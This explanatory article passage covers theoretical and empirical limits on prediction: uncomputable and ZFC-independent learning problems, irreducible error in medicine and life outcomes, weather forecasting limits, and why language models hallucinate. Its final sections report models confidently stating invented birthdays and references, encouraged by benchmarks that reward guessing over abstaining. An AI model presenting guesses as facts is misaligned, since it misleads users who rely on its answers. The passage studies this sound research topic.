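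There is also a limit to finding such predictors by proof. If a consistent formal system can express the claim that a predictor learns all sequences up to a given complexity, then above some level of complexity it cannot prove that claim for any predictor. If it could, a short program could search through all possible proofs, find one that proves the claim, and print the predictor it was about. That program would be a short description of a predictor that has no short description, which is a contradiction. Legg estimates that the limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language.

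These limits come from sequences that are extremely slow to compute. Legg proved that one fixed, simple predictor learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, produces the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. That includes any pattern a computer could generate at a practical speed. But the predictor is far too slow to use, so the limit for patterns of practical interest is computing time. To predict the 51st bit, it runs every program of up to 50 bits for 2⁵¹ steps each, which could take about 160,000 years on a computer performing a billion billion steps a second.

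### A learning problem that set theory cannot settle

For some learning problems, the usual axioms of mathematics do not determine whether a learner exists. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues found the first example in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (2017; journal version 2019). These axioms, called ZFC, are the standard axioms for set theory, and a statement is *independent* of them if they neither prove nor refute it.

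The PAC formula above does not apply to infinite sets of rules. For ordinary yes-or-no problems, a set of rules, finite or infinite, is learnable in the PAC sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. The eight rules in the first table have a VC dimension of three, because they label A, B and C in all eight ways. Exam pass marks have a VC dimension of one, because no pass mark fails a higher score while passing a lower one. The researchers began by asking whether a similar number exists for a broader class of problems.

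In *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, Hart (2019) retells the example that motivates the problem. A website's operator wants to show the advertisement that will interest the largest share of future visitors, but has only a sample of past visitors to go on. In the abstract version, visitors are points on the line between 0 and 1, and each visit is a draw from an unknown distribution over a finite or countable collection of points. From a sample, the learner must choose a finite set of points that contains nearly all of the probability. The question is whether some sample size is large enough for every such distribution.

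Naming only the points in the sample is not enough. If the probability is spread evenly over a million points, a sample of 100 contains at most one ten-thousandth of it. If the visitors were whole numbers, the learner could easily solve the problem by naming every number from 0 up to the largest in the sample. After 100 examples, the chance that the next number is larger than all of them is at most 1 in 101, because each of the 101 numbers is equally likely to be the largest. This method fails on a line because there are infinitely many points between 0 and any other point.

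Ben-David and colleagues turned the question into a game for two cooperating players. Alice receives a finite set of points and sends some of them to Bob, who must reply with a finite set that contains all of Alice's points. If the points are whole numbers, she need only send the largest. A learner exists if and only if the players have a strategy in which Alice never sends more than some fixed number of points. Such a strategy lets the learner use a few of its examples to reconstruct a finite set that covers the rest.

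The outcome depends on how many points there are. Mathematicians call the infinite sizes ℵ₀ (aleph-zero, the size of the set of whole numbers), ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on, in increasing order. Alice can manage with at most k points exactly when the whole set is smaller than ℵₖ. The set of points on a line is larger than ℵ₀, but ZFC does not determine its exact size. If the continuum hypothesis is true, the size is ℵ₁, so two points are enough and a learner exists. If the size is larger than ℵₖ for every whole number k, no learner exists. Both possibilities are consistent with ZFC.

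The 2019 version is titled *Learnability can be undecidable*. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, calls this result "independent" and reserves "undecidable" for questions that no computer program can answer. The distinction matters because a "learner" here is any mathematical function from samples to finite sets, whether or not a computer could calculate it.

Hart objects that such a function has little to do with learning as people practise it. He proves that no learner for this problem is Borel measurable, a regularity condition he uses to separate functions resembling algorithms from arbitrary ones. He therefore considers the problem impossible, whatever the size of the line. He also notes that the website could just as well label its visitors with fractions. Fractions can be listed one after another like the whole numbers, so Alice again needs to send only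 one point, and the answer no longer depends on set theory. Ben-David and colleagues accept that their case may not arise in practice, but they take it to show that the definitions of learning theory are sensitive to the choice of axioms.

A later example depends on infinite sets in the same way. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) studies learners that see only positive examples, like a doctor whose records list confirmed cases of a disease but rarely list people confirmed to be free of it. The learner must choose its answer from a given set of rules. For one such set, with a VC dimension of two, a learner that makes random choices can provably succeed, but ZFC does not settle whether a learner that makes no random choices can. The paper also gives conditions that settle the question in ZFC whenever the possible inputs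 form a countable set, which is always true for a computer because its inputs are finite strings of symbols.

### Accurate networks that no algorithm can find

The last obstacle arises in practical engineering problems such as MRI. A scanner takes fewer measurements than the image has points, so many different images fit the same measurements. A standard remedy is to choose an image that fits and is also simple, meaning that most of the numbers describing it are zero. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2021), in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, asked whether a training algorithm can produce a neural network that makes this choice accurately.

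They proved that an accurate network always exists for the mathematical problems behind this remedy. They also constructed classes of these problems in which no algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can find a network accurate beyond a certain number of digits. An algorithm can find a less accurate network, but there is no limit to how much training data it may need. At a lower accuracy still, a small amount of data is enough.

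A small problem of the same kind shows how an answer can exist without any program being able to find it. Given two numbers a and b, both close to 1, find x and y such that

ax + by = 1 and |x| + |y| is as small as possible.

If a is larger than b, the best answer is x = 1/a and y = 0. If b is larger, it is x = 0 and y = 1/b. If they are equal, several answers are equally good. Suppose a program can read a and b only as decimal approximations, to as many digits as it asks for. When both numbers are exactly 1, the program must stop reading at some point and give an answer. Suppose it stops after 50 digits. It would then give the same answer if a were larger than b by 10^(−60), or smaller by the same amount, because the digits it read would be the same. The correct answers in those two cases are close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the program is badly wrong in at least one of them.

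The theorem in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* holds even for machines that could solve problems no real computer can, so more computing power would not help. The argument does not use a diagonal construction. The theorem's practical importance depends on where the accuracy limit falls. In a numerical test, two kinds of network had errors of 0.26 to 0.30 on one class of problems, about 0.003 on a second, and a few millionths on a third.

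Colbrook, Antun and Hansen also found conditions under which an algorithm can produce a network that is both accurate and stable, where stable means that small changes in the measurements do not change the output much. Roughly, two simple images that differ noticeably must also produce noticeably different measurements. With suitable sampling, MRI can meet this condition with high probability. The networks they built for such cases withstood disturbances designed to cause the largest possible errors. The researchers still found a trade-off between stability and accuracy. Another network, trained on images made of ellipses, was quite stable but almost completely erased an added detail that was unlike anything in its training images.

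## Predicting illness, life outcomes and weather

Even a program that has learned the best possible rule will misjudge some patients if an ill person and a healthy one can have the same test result. The *irreducible error*, or Bayes error, is the lowest error rate any method can reach with the information it has.

Suppose half the people who take a blood test are ill, and the readings follow one bell curve in healthy people and another in ill people. Both curves have the same standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings spread around their average, and the average for the ill is two standard deviations higher. The rule with the fewest errors is to call a person ill if the reading is above the midpoint between the two averages. The ill outnumber the healthy at every reading above the midpoint, and the reverse is true below it, so moving the cut-off either way would create more errors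 than it removed. The midpoint is one standard deviation above the healthy average, and 15.9% of values on a bell curve lie more than one standard deviation above the average, so the rule misclassifies 15.9% of healthy people and, by symmetry, 15.9% of the ill.

For any yes-or-no question,

irreducible error = average of the smaller of p(x) and 1 − p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the answer is yes for input x, and the average runs over all inputs. In the blood test, p(x) is 50% at a reading of 1, 88% at 2 and 98% at 3. Calling everyone with a reading of 2 ill is the right decision, and it is wrong for 12% of them.

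If everyone takes a second test of the same quality, with errors independent of the first, the average of a person's two readings still differs by 2 between the groups, but its standard deviation falls from 1 to 1/√2, about 0.71. The cut-off is now 1.41 standard deviations from each group's average, and the best possible error rate drops to 7.9%. Four independent tests would lower it to 2.3%, and 23 would bring it below one in a million. The errors of real tests are rarely independent, because a harmless trait that raises someone's reading does so every time. Only a different kind of test will reveal that mistake.

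The 15.9% therefore applies to a single reading of this test, not to the disease. It also depends on how common the illness is among the people tested. If only one person in a hundred were ill, the rule with the fewest errors would classify people as ill only if their reading was above about 3.3. It would misclassify only 0.95% of people, but it would miss nine-tenths of the ill. A doctor who wanted to catch more of them would choose a lower cut-off and accept more errors in total.

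### From one dataset to all of AI

Gershenson's dog breeds overlap in age, weight and height, so some error in telling them apart is irreducible. In the article that Naked Capitalism republished, he bases a wider argument on his group's attempt to predict which students would finish their degrees on time, in a study of more than half a million students at Mexico's national university. The best algorithms, including one written for the task, were right about 80% of the time. Many students had the same grades, age, gender and socioeconomic status on record, yet some finished on time and others didn't. Gershenson adds that a pregnancy, a lost job or a death in the family can upset a student's plans after the first year, so even data on infinitely many students wouldn't eliminate errors.

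He then turns to medicine, where a fever can come from a respiratory or digestive illness, and people with the same disease can have different symptoms. He concludes that overlaps in health data would keep AI from being error-free, and that human supervision may always be necessary where health is at stake.

Gershenson and his co-authors tried to put a number on such overlaps. Franco, Febres and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Misclassification*, define a "classificability limit", intended as the highest accuracy that any method could reach on a problem. They base it on entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which is zero where all cases have the same label and greatest where the labels are evenly mixed. To estimate the limit, they take each case in a dataset, find the cases most similar to it, and calculate the entropy of their labels. With the scaling they chose, the logarithms in the entropy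 formula cancel, leaving

estimated limit = average share of the commonest label among a case's neighbours.

If 12 of a student's 16 nearest neighbours finished on time, that student contributes 75% to the average.

The estimated limit depends on how many neighbours the method uses. It rises to 100% if the neighbourhood shrinks until each case stands alone, because nothing overlaps, and falls to the share of the most common label if the neighbourhood grows to include the whole dataset. Franco and colleagues used between 6 and 32 neighbours on real datasets, and for most datasets the estimate came close to the accuracy of the best of four standard classifiers.

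For several datasets, though, the classifiers beat the estimated limit. One dataset rates cars by six attributes, and a small decision tree can learn the ratings perfectly because the attributes fully determine them. The method still put the limit well below the accuracy the classifiers reached, since a car's nearest neighbours often have a different rating. It also underestimated the limit for handwritten digits, probably because a 1 and a 7 can be similar pixel by pixel. The estimates became less reliable as the number of labels grew.

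Other ways of estimating irreducible error also need a lot of data. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025), in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, tested several of them on artificial problems with two labels, where they could calculate the true value. For 95% of the estimates to fall within a range less than five percentage points wide, they needed at least 1,000 examples of each label, and 2,500 when each example had only four features. A range of nearly five points is still too wide to distinguish a problem with no irreducible error from one where 2% of answers must be wrong. Mislabelled examples can also make a problem with no irreducible error appear to have some.

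Gershenson's student example is stronger evidence than these estimates. If two students have identical records but different outcomes, no method that uses only the records can be right about both. The 80% accuracy alone would not establish this limit, because all the algorithms might have missed the same pattern.

The limit found in such a dataset applies to AI in general only if no obtainable information would settle the doubtful cases. A photograph would separate the malamute from the Doberman, and a chest X-ray may reveal the cause of a fever. Franco and colleagues suggest using their limit to guide the search for more informative measurements. The deciding information is more likely to be unobtainable for the students, whose graduation depends partly on future events, than for a patient who arrives with a bone already broken.

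Irreducible error does not show that a human must supervise the program, because a doctor who reads the same record faces the same minimum error rate. Supervision helps if the doctor knows something that the record omits, for example from examining the patient, or if the program makes more errors than the best possible rule would. Both situations are common, but they depend on the particular program and clinic, and further measurements or better training could change them.

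### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families Challenge, which ended in 2017, was a much larger attempt to predict people's lives. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that 160 teams competed to predict six outcomes, including school grades, eviction and job loss. The data came from a study that had followed thousands of American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Teams could use information collected up to the child's ninth birthday to predict outcomes when the child was 15. The organisers withheld some families' outcomes and used them to score the predictions.

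For school grades, the teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child and 2,121 children whose grades they could learn from. The score was

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of guessing the average for everyone),

so a perfect prediction would score 1 and guessing the average would score 0. The best score for grades was 0.19. Because the errors are squared, this means that the typical error was only 10% smaller than with the average as the guess. Scores for the other five outcomes were also low, and the best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model.

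Raw error rates can again mislead for the yes-or-no outcomes. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a later reanalysis, only 6% of the families in the training data had experienced an eviction. A program that always predicted "no eviction" would have been right for 94% of them without learning anything.

Salganik and colleagues found that the error depended strongly on which family the teams were predicting and only weakly on the technique. This suggests that the error came more from the data than from the algorithms. Some of the remaining error may still have been reducible, because every team learned from the same small sample and could have missed the same patterns. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) offers two possible explanations: lives may be inherently unpredictable over six years, and machine learning works best when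 the future resembles the past.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, looked for the reasons by interviewing 40 of the families. They chose many whose child's grades had turned out far better or worse than the best algorithm predicted. Each family's main interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual grades, so that this knowledge would not steer the conversation.

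Their analysis divides the average squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error.

Irreducible error is the variation in grades among children with identical data. Learning error is the gap between the algorithm's prediction and the true average grade for such children, which is the best possible prediction for them. The interviews revealed three sources of irreducible error.

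Some events happened after the last survey the teams could use. A girl whom the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood until her father died unexpectedly. Her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles, a boy who attended an online school, spent one term in the basement, where he often played video games. The algorithm had predicted an average grade of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but he reported 1.75 for that term. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs.

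Other influences were already present by age nine, but the surveys did not cover them. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities for a time, and an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning. Her predicted grade was 3.04, and her actual grade was 3.75. In other cases, the survey covered the right subject, but the answer options were too crude. Hennessey said that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. The algorithm predicted a grade of 2.71 for her, and she reported 1.25. These accounts come from a small, hand-picked group looking back on their lives, so they show what can make a prediction wrong but not how common each cause is.

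Learning error was probably large too. If each of the 12,942 pieces of information about a child had only two possible values, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. An algorithm must therefore guess how to generalise from a few thousand cases. Even if an expert narrowed the list to 1,000 items and considered them only singly and in pairs, the algorithm would have to estimate 500,500 numbers.

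"More data" could therefore mean more families or more questions. Adding families reduces learning error, as in PAC learning, but leaves irreducible error unchanged. Adding questions can reduce irreducible error, but it can also increase learning error because the algorithm has more possible patterns to sort through. Nobody knows how much of the Challenge's error is of each kind. Lundberg and colleagues expect low accuracy to be normal when surveys of this kind are used to predict life outcomes, except possibly when the forecast covers a very short time or an outcome's past value is a good guide to its future value.

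### Why small errors ruin weather forecasts

The weather obeys known physical laws, so a perfect measurement of the atmosphere and a perfect model would in principle yield a perfect forecast. Real measurements contain small errors, and these grow. If an error doubles every d days, then

error after t days = starting error × 2^(t/d).

If forecast errors double every day, measuring the starting conditions ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only 3.3 days, and measuring them a thousand times more accurately extends it by about ten. Each extra day requires halving the starting error. Under this formula alone, a forecast could extend any number of days if the starting error were small enough.

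In 1969 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz described a more serious obstacle. Errors in small features of the atmosphere, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large features and spread to them. Measuring ever smaller features accurately therefore extends the forecast by less and less. For example, if one improvement adds five days and each further improvement adds half as much as the last, the total is 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + …, which never exceeds ten days. Under these conditions, no imperfect measurement could extend the forecast beyond a fixed limit.

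The usual figure of two weeks predates this argument. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Lorenz's model left out important processes, and he later accepted that it was unsuitable for calculating the limit. More realistic models have given somewhat longer limits. In one set of experiments, two almost identical simulations diverged until they no longer usefully resembled each other, which took 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

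### Forecasts adjusted afterwards

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind that learned to predict weather from records covering 1979 to 2015. GraphCast takes two snapshots of the global atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the next one, then uses that prediction to make another, and so on. Because it is a neural network, researchers can efficiently calculate how a small change in the starting conditions would alter the forecast's error many days later.

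Researchers ran the weather model GraphCast from 732 starting times in 2020 and compared each forecast with the weather that followed. They then repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, at first over two days and then over longer periods. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every forecast. For 61 of the starting times, they extended the adjustment to 32 days. These forecasts remained useful, by a common standard, for 27.5 days and were measurably better than the unadjusted ones for 33 days.

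Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments required knowing the later weather. Vonich and Hakim claim only that suitable starting conditions exist, and that the real atmosphere may therefore be predictable for longer than two weeks at large scales. They note that the average adjustment was about the size of ordinary measurement error and formed a physically sensible pattern that strengthened tropical air circulation. Other research suggests that this circulation is too weak in the records they started from.

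The adjustments may instead have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. If they had only corrected the measurements, they should have helped other models about as much. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, a neural network with a different design, its error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information, which may explain some of the gap. GraphCast is also a poor test of Lorenz's mechanism, because the version they used divides the world into cells about 100 kilometres across and lacks the rapid growth of small-scale errors that his argument depends on.

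In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) later left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 dates in 2017. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% when they adjusted the starting conditions instead and 80% when they adjusted both. A correction with only 1,536 adjustable numbers, in a model with more than 36 million, reduced the error on the tenth day by 71%. Small changes can grow into large ones over the course of a forecast, which makes weather hard to predict but also makes it easy to steer a forecast toward an outcome that is already known.

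The researchers then allowed a change to the starting conditions only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The benefit to Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%, while the benefit to GraphCast from the starting conditions alone fell from 79% to 31%. Much of the original improvement was evidently specific to GraphCast. The remaining changes could still be wrong even though they improve both models' forecasts, because the two models could share the same faults.

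Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that their 30-day result shows a longer natural limit. Some of the forecast skill may come from overfitting, in which a method matches the particular weather it was fitted to without capturing how weather works, and they cannot yet say how much. Their experiments weaken the case that two weeks is a settled limit, but they have not produced a forecast made in advance that has skill beyond two weeks.

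### The best forecast of an uncertain event

Better measurement would remove some of the uncertainty in all three examples. A second blood test, a question about helpful neighbours or a denser network of weather stations would each supply an existing fact that the forecaster lacked. Statisticians call uncertainty that such measurements could remove epistemic. They call uncertainty that would remain after all of them aleatory, and their usual example is the toss of a fair coin. Which kind applies depends on when the forecast is due. Charles spent his term in the basement after he was nine, so only a later survey could have recorded it. Under Lorenz's argument, the weather three weeks ahead is uncertain in practice for anyone without perfect measurements, even if physical laws determine it.

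A forecaster who cannot remove the uncertainty can still report it accurately. Suppose the true probability of rain, given everything the forecaster knows, is p, and the forecast says q. A common penalty is the squared difference between q and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The average penalty is then

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when q equals p. If p is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an average penalty of 0.21, and a forecast of 100% has an average penalty of 0.30. Without further information, no forecast can bring the average penalty below 0.21. Like Lundberg and colleagues, the formula divides the error into a part due to the limits of the available information and a part due to the forecaster.

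One dry day does not show that a 70% forecast of rain was wrong. Checking such forecasts requires collecting many of them and seeing whether it rained about 70% of the time. This agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right is called *calibration*. In the blood-test example, a program should give an 88% probability of illness to everyone with a reading of 2. Among 1,000 such people, usually between 860 and 900 should be ill.

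A perfectly calibrated program can still predict less well than the test allows. Half the people in the example are ill, so a program that ignored the test and said "50%" to everyone would be perfectly calibrated, with an average penalty of 0.25. Using the reading to give each person the correct probability would lower the average penalty to about 0.11, the lowest possible with one test. A program that said only "ill" or "healthy", using the best cut-off, would have an average penalty of 0.159, because it would give the same certainty for a reading of 1.1 as for a reading of 4.

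The best possible forecast depends on the information available. For someone with a first reading of 2, a second reading of 2 would raise the probability of illness from 88% to 98%, and a second reading of 0 would lower it to 50%. The 88% was still correct given only the first reading. A record of past forecasts can show whether they were poorly calibrated, but not whether an unmeasured fact would have made sharper forecasts possible.

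Forecasts that are often wrong about individuals can still improve decisions. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate that using an algorithm instead of judges to decide who gets bail could cut the number of people in jail awaiting trial by 40% without increasing crime. The algorithm would misjudge many defendants, but it should be compared with the judges, who have to predict the same uncertain behaviour.

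## Factual questions put to language models

A language model usually answers a question with a plain statement rather than a probability, and its wording may not show whether it had any basis for the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

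Developers train a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text, which also lets it assign a probability to any longer piece of text. In *post-training*, developers adjust the model to answer questions helpfully and avoid falsehoods. Researchers disagree about whether these stages could ever produce a model that does not hallucinate, and part of the disagreement is about what counts as a hallucination.

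### Every model fails on some possible truth

Xu and colleagues used the diagonal argument to show that for every language model there is a computable set of correct answers under which the model is wrong on infinitely many questions. Their theorem assumes that the model is a program that always finishes, and that every question has exactly one correct answer, which some other program could compute. It also assumes that the model learns the correct answers only from question-and-answer examples, of which it may see any finite number.

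The theorem still applies if several models vote on an answer, or if a model checks its own work. Xu and colleagues accept that it does not cover a model that can use a search engine, database or calculator, because the model then gets information about the correct answers from something other than training examples.

The paper also lists tasks that are too long for any current model. One is to write out every string of n letters that uses only a and b. There are 2ⁿ such strings, or about 10¹⁵ when n = 50, so a model whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n cannot write them all out once n is large.

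A program could answer the question about Kalai's birthday by looking up one date, so it is not that kind of problem. Xu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their theorem does not account for hallucinations on problems that a model has enough computing power to solve. They still conclude that language models should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids such as human control. That may be good advice, but the theorem gives little support for it because it does not set an error rate.

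### How much data would make errors rare

Suzuki and colleagues accept the theorem and prove a slightly stronger version, in which there is a single set of correct answers for which every possible model hallucinates. They also prove that, whatever the correct answers are, enough training examples can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small. This result requires that the training questions be drawn independently from the same distribution as users' questions, and that every training answer be acceptable. The proof assumes nothing about grammar or meaning, and the correct answers need not be computable.

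The proof relies on a program that memorises. It stores every training question with its answer, repeats the stored answer if the question comes up again, and otherwise returns a blank, which counts as an error. We can choose a length n such that very few questions have more than n characters. Only finitely many questions have n characters or fewer, so with enough examples the program will almost certainly have stored all of them except some that are too rare to matter.

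Let K be the number of characters in the alphabet raised to the power n + 1, and let q be the share of questions longer than n characters. If q is less than half the tolerated error rate ε, and less than half the permitted chance of an unlucky sample δ, then it is enough to have

m ≥ (K/q) ln(K/2q)

examples. Suppose questions use only the 26 letters and a space, and slightly under 0.5% of them have more than 20 characters, which is enough for "who wrote hamlet" but not for much more. An error rate below 1% with 99% confidence then takes about 2 × 10³⁴ examples. If eight billion people each wrote one question a second, they would need nearly 70 million billion years to produce them.

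A better program could not avoid this problem without further assumptions. Suzuki and colleagues use a no-free-lunch theorem to show that the amount of data required must grow exponentially with the length of the questions. Below a certain number of examples, every learning method has an average error rate of at least one half for some set of correct answers and some distribution of questions. The required amount of data is therefore unattainable for questions of ordinary length.

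Suzuki and colleagues say this too, and add that real models should need far less, because language has regularities that the theorem ignores. "Who wrote Hamlet" and "who is the author of Hamlet" have the same answer, and a model that has learned this need not memorise both. But assumptions that are both true of natural language and precise enough for a proof are hard to find, so the theorem gives no realistic figure. Its other conditions are also demanding. Training text contains falsehoods, although Suzuki and colleagues say that their argument essentially holds if the most frequent answer to each question is acceptable. They also treat the correct answers as fixed, but the answer to "who is the prime minister?" changes.

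### Producing statements and judging them

Suzuki and colleagues blame the errors people meet in practice on the training data or the algorithm. Kalai and colleagues trace many of them to pretraining. A revised version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Their argument begins with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. A pretrained model can do this because it gives every statement a probability, and statements above some cut-off can count as valid.

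To test the model as a classifier, imagine a pile of plausible statements. Half are valid and come from the same source as the training text, which for the sake of argument contains no errors. The other half are false, picked evenly from all the plausible false statements. Write |E| for the number of plausible false statements and |V| for the number of valid ones, and set the cut-off at 1/|E|. Then

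error rate of the statements produced ≥ 2 × (error rate as a classifier) − |V|/|E| − miscalibration.

One of the two kinds of mistake the classifier can make is accepting a false statement. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test set, but the model gives any that the classifier accepts a probability above 1/|E|. The model therefore produces that statement at least twice as often as it appears in the test set.

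The classifier may also reject valid statements. The model gives each rejected statement a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rejected valid statements together get at most |V|/|E|. The source of the training text may produce them much more often than that. If the model gives everything below the cut-off, true and false together, the same total probability as the source does, then the probability missing from the valid statements must have gone to false ones. The last term in the formula, miscalibration, is the difference between the model's total and the source's total below the cut-off.

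If a model has never seen a person's birthday, it has no basis for choosing among the 365 possible statements, of which one is valid and 364 are false. It gives each a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. Half of the pile it classifies is valid and half is false, so its error rate is 1/2. The two totals below the cut-off are both 1, so there is no miscalibration. The formula then gives a minimum error rate for the model of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also about 99.7%.

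This argument applies to any program that assigns probabilities to texts, regardless of how the program works or whether it produces one word at a time.

### Facts that appear only once

To estimate how often a model will encounter a birthday it has never seen, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Turing. A birthday statement in the training text would have been new to someone who had read all the others only if that person's birthday appears nowhere else. The share of statements that appear exactly once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next statement from the same source will be about someone new.

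If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data appear only once, the model will not have seen about 20% of the birthdays that come up later. It can only guess at these, so it will get nearly all of them wrong unless it declines to answer. A pretrained model should therefore hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The theorem would still hold if the model had memorised every birthday that appeared once, because the errors can come from birthdays it never saw.

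The full proof is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Training reveals nothing about the unseen birthdays, so one can imagine that somebody chooses them at random after training has finished. No classifier can then do better on them than a coin toss, on average, and the inequality turns this into errors in what the model produces. If N is the number of training statements and s is the share that appear once, then with 99% probability

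hallucination rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration,

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for birthdays. With s = 20%, 100 million statements and no miscalibration, the minimum is 18.0%. With only 10,000 statements the formula guarantees nothing. The supplement also describes a calibrated program that comes close to the minimum. It memorises every answer it has seen, and for the others it either picks a date at random or says "I don't know", in the same proportion as the source. With 100 million statements, its hallucination rate is at most 20.1%.

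These figures depend on a simplified world in which birthdays are random and independent of one another, each date can be written in only one way, and users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues cite later experiments by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns as largely confirming the relationship.

The formula sets no minimum error rate for facts that appear many times in the training data, such as the capitals of most countries, and models rarely get these wrong. However, models have often invented references to books and articles, even though real references are also repeated in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

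Some errors go away with a better model. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and its answers were 2 or 3. Models receive text in chunks, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

### Why a calibrated model guesses

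Calibration is a virtue in the weather forecaster, but it leads a pretrained language model to state falsehoods because the two report uncertainty differently. A forecaster who knows nothing about a person's birthday can say that each date has a probability of 1 in 365. A pretrained model with the same uncertainty produces each date about once in 365 attempts, and states it as fact each time.

Pretraining pushes models towards this behaviour by rewarding them for giving high probability to the training text, using the same logarithmic loss as in Solomonoff's predictor. If a model gave too little total probability to the texts above the cut-off, multiplying all their probabilities by one suitable number and rescaling the rest would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the miscalibration in their formula equals the rate at which the loss would change under such an adjustment, so it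 must be zero once no small adjustment improves the model. This is a weak form of calibration, because it compares totals at a single cut-off. OpenAI's published charts for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after post-training.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not stop a calibrated model from giving wrong answers. Suppose the source gives a certain person's birthday 80% of the time and "I don't know" the other 20%, and the training sample happens not to include the birthday. The model copies these proportions, so it answers "I don't know" 20% of the time and gives a date the other 80%, almost always a wrong one.

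A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors here. It would assign a probability of 1 to a reply that the source gives only 20% of the time, so its miscalibration would be 0.8, which is large enough to reduce the formula's minimum error rate to zero. In general, a model that avoids these errors has to depart from the proportions it learned in pretraining, and post-training can make it do so.

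For this reason Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models. They describe a system that never hallucinates, built from a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it says "I don't know" to any question outside its range. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, makes the same point and adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real-world questions have no available answer. A system could therefore avoid wrong answers by declining some questions, even though no system can answer every question correctly.

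Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as an error, but they grant that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that once a model answers any question outside its training data, it is wrong under some possible set of correct answers. The same is true of the calculator, which would be wrong about 3 + 8 if the right answer were 12, but a user cares only about the actual answers. However, the calculator example does not show that anyone can build a system that answers questions without hallucinating and has the range of a modern chatbot.

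### What a guess is worth

Post-training reduces hallucinations but has not eliminated them. Kalai and colleagues put part of the blame on the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know". Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale on which "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with some factual errors earns 5 or 6.

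Ranking by accuracy alone puts OpenAI's o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, by 20.6% to 16.0%. But o4-mini also answered 76.8% of the questions wrongly, against 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of the rest. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini came out slightly ahead, with 21.8% right against 20.2% for o4-mini.

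The remedy is old. Some school examinations take points off for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs 3. If the chance of being right is c, the expected score for answering is

c − 3(1 − c) = 4c − 3,

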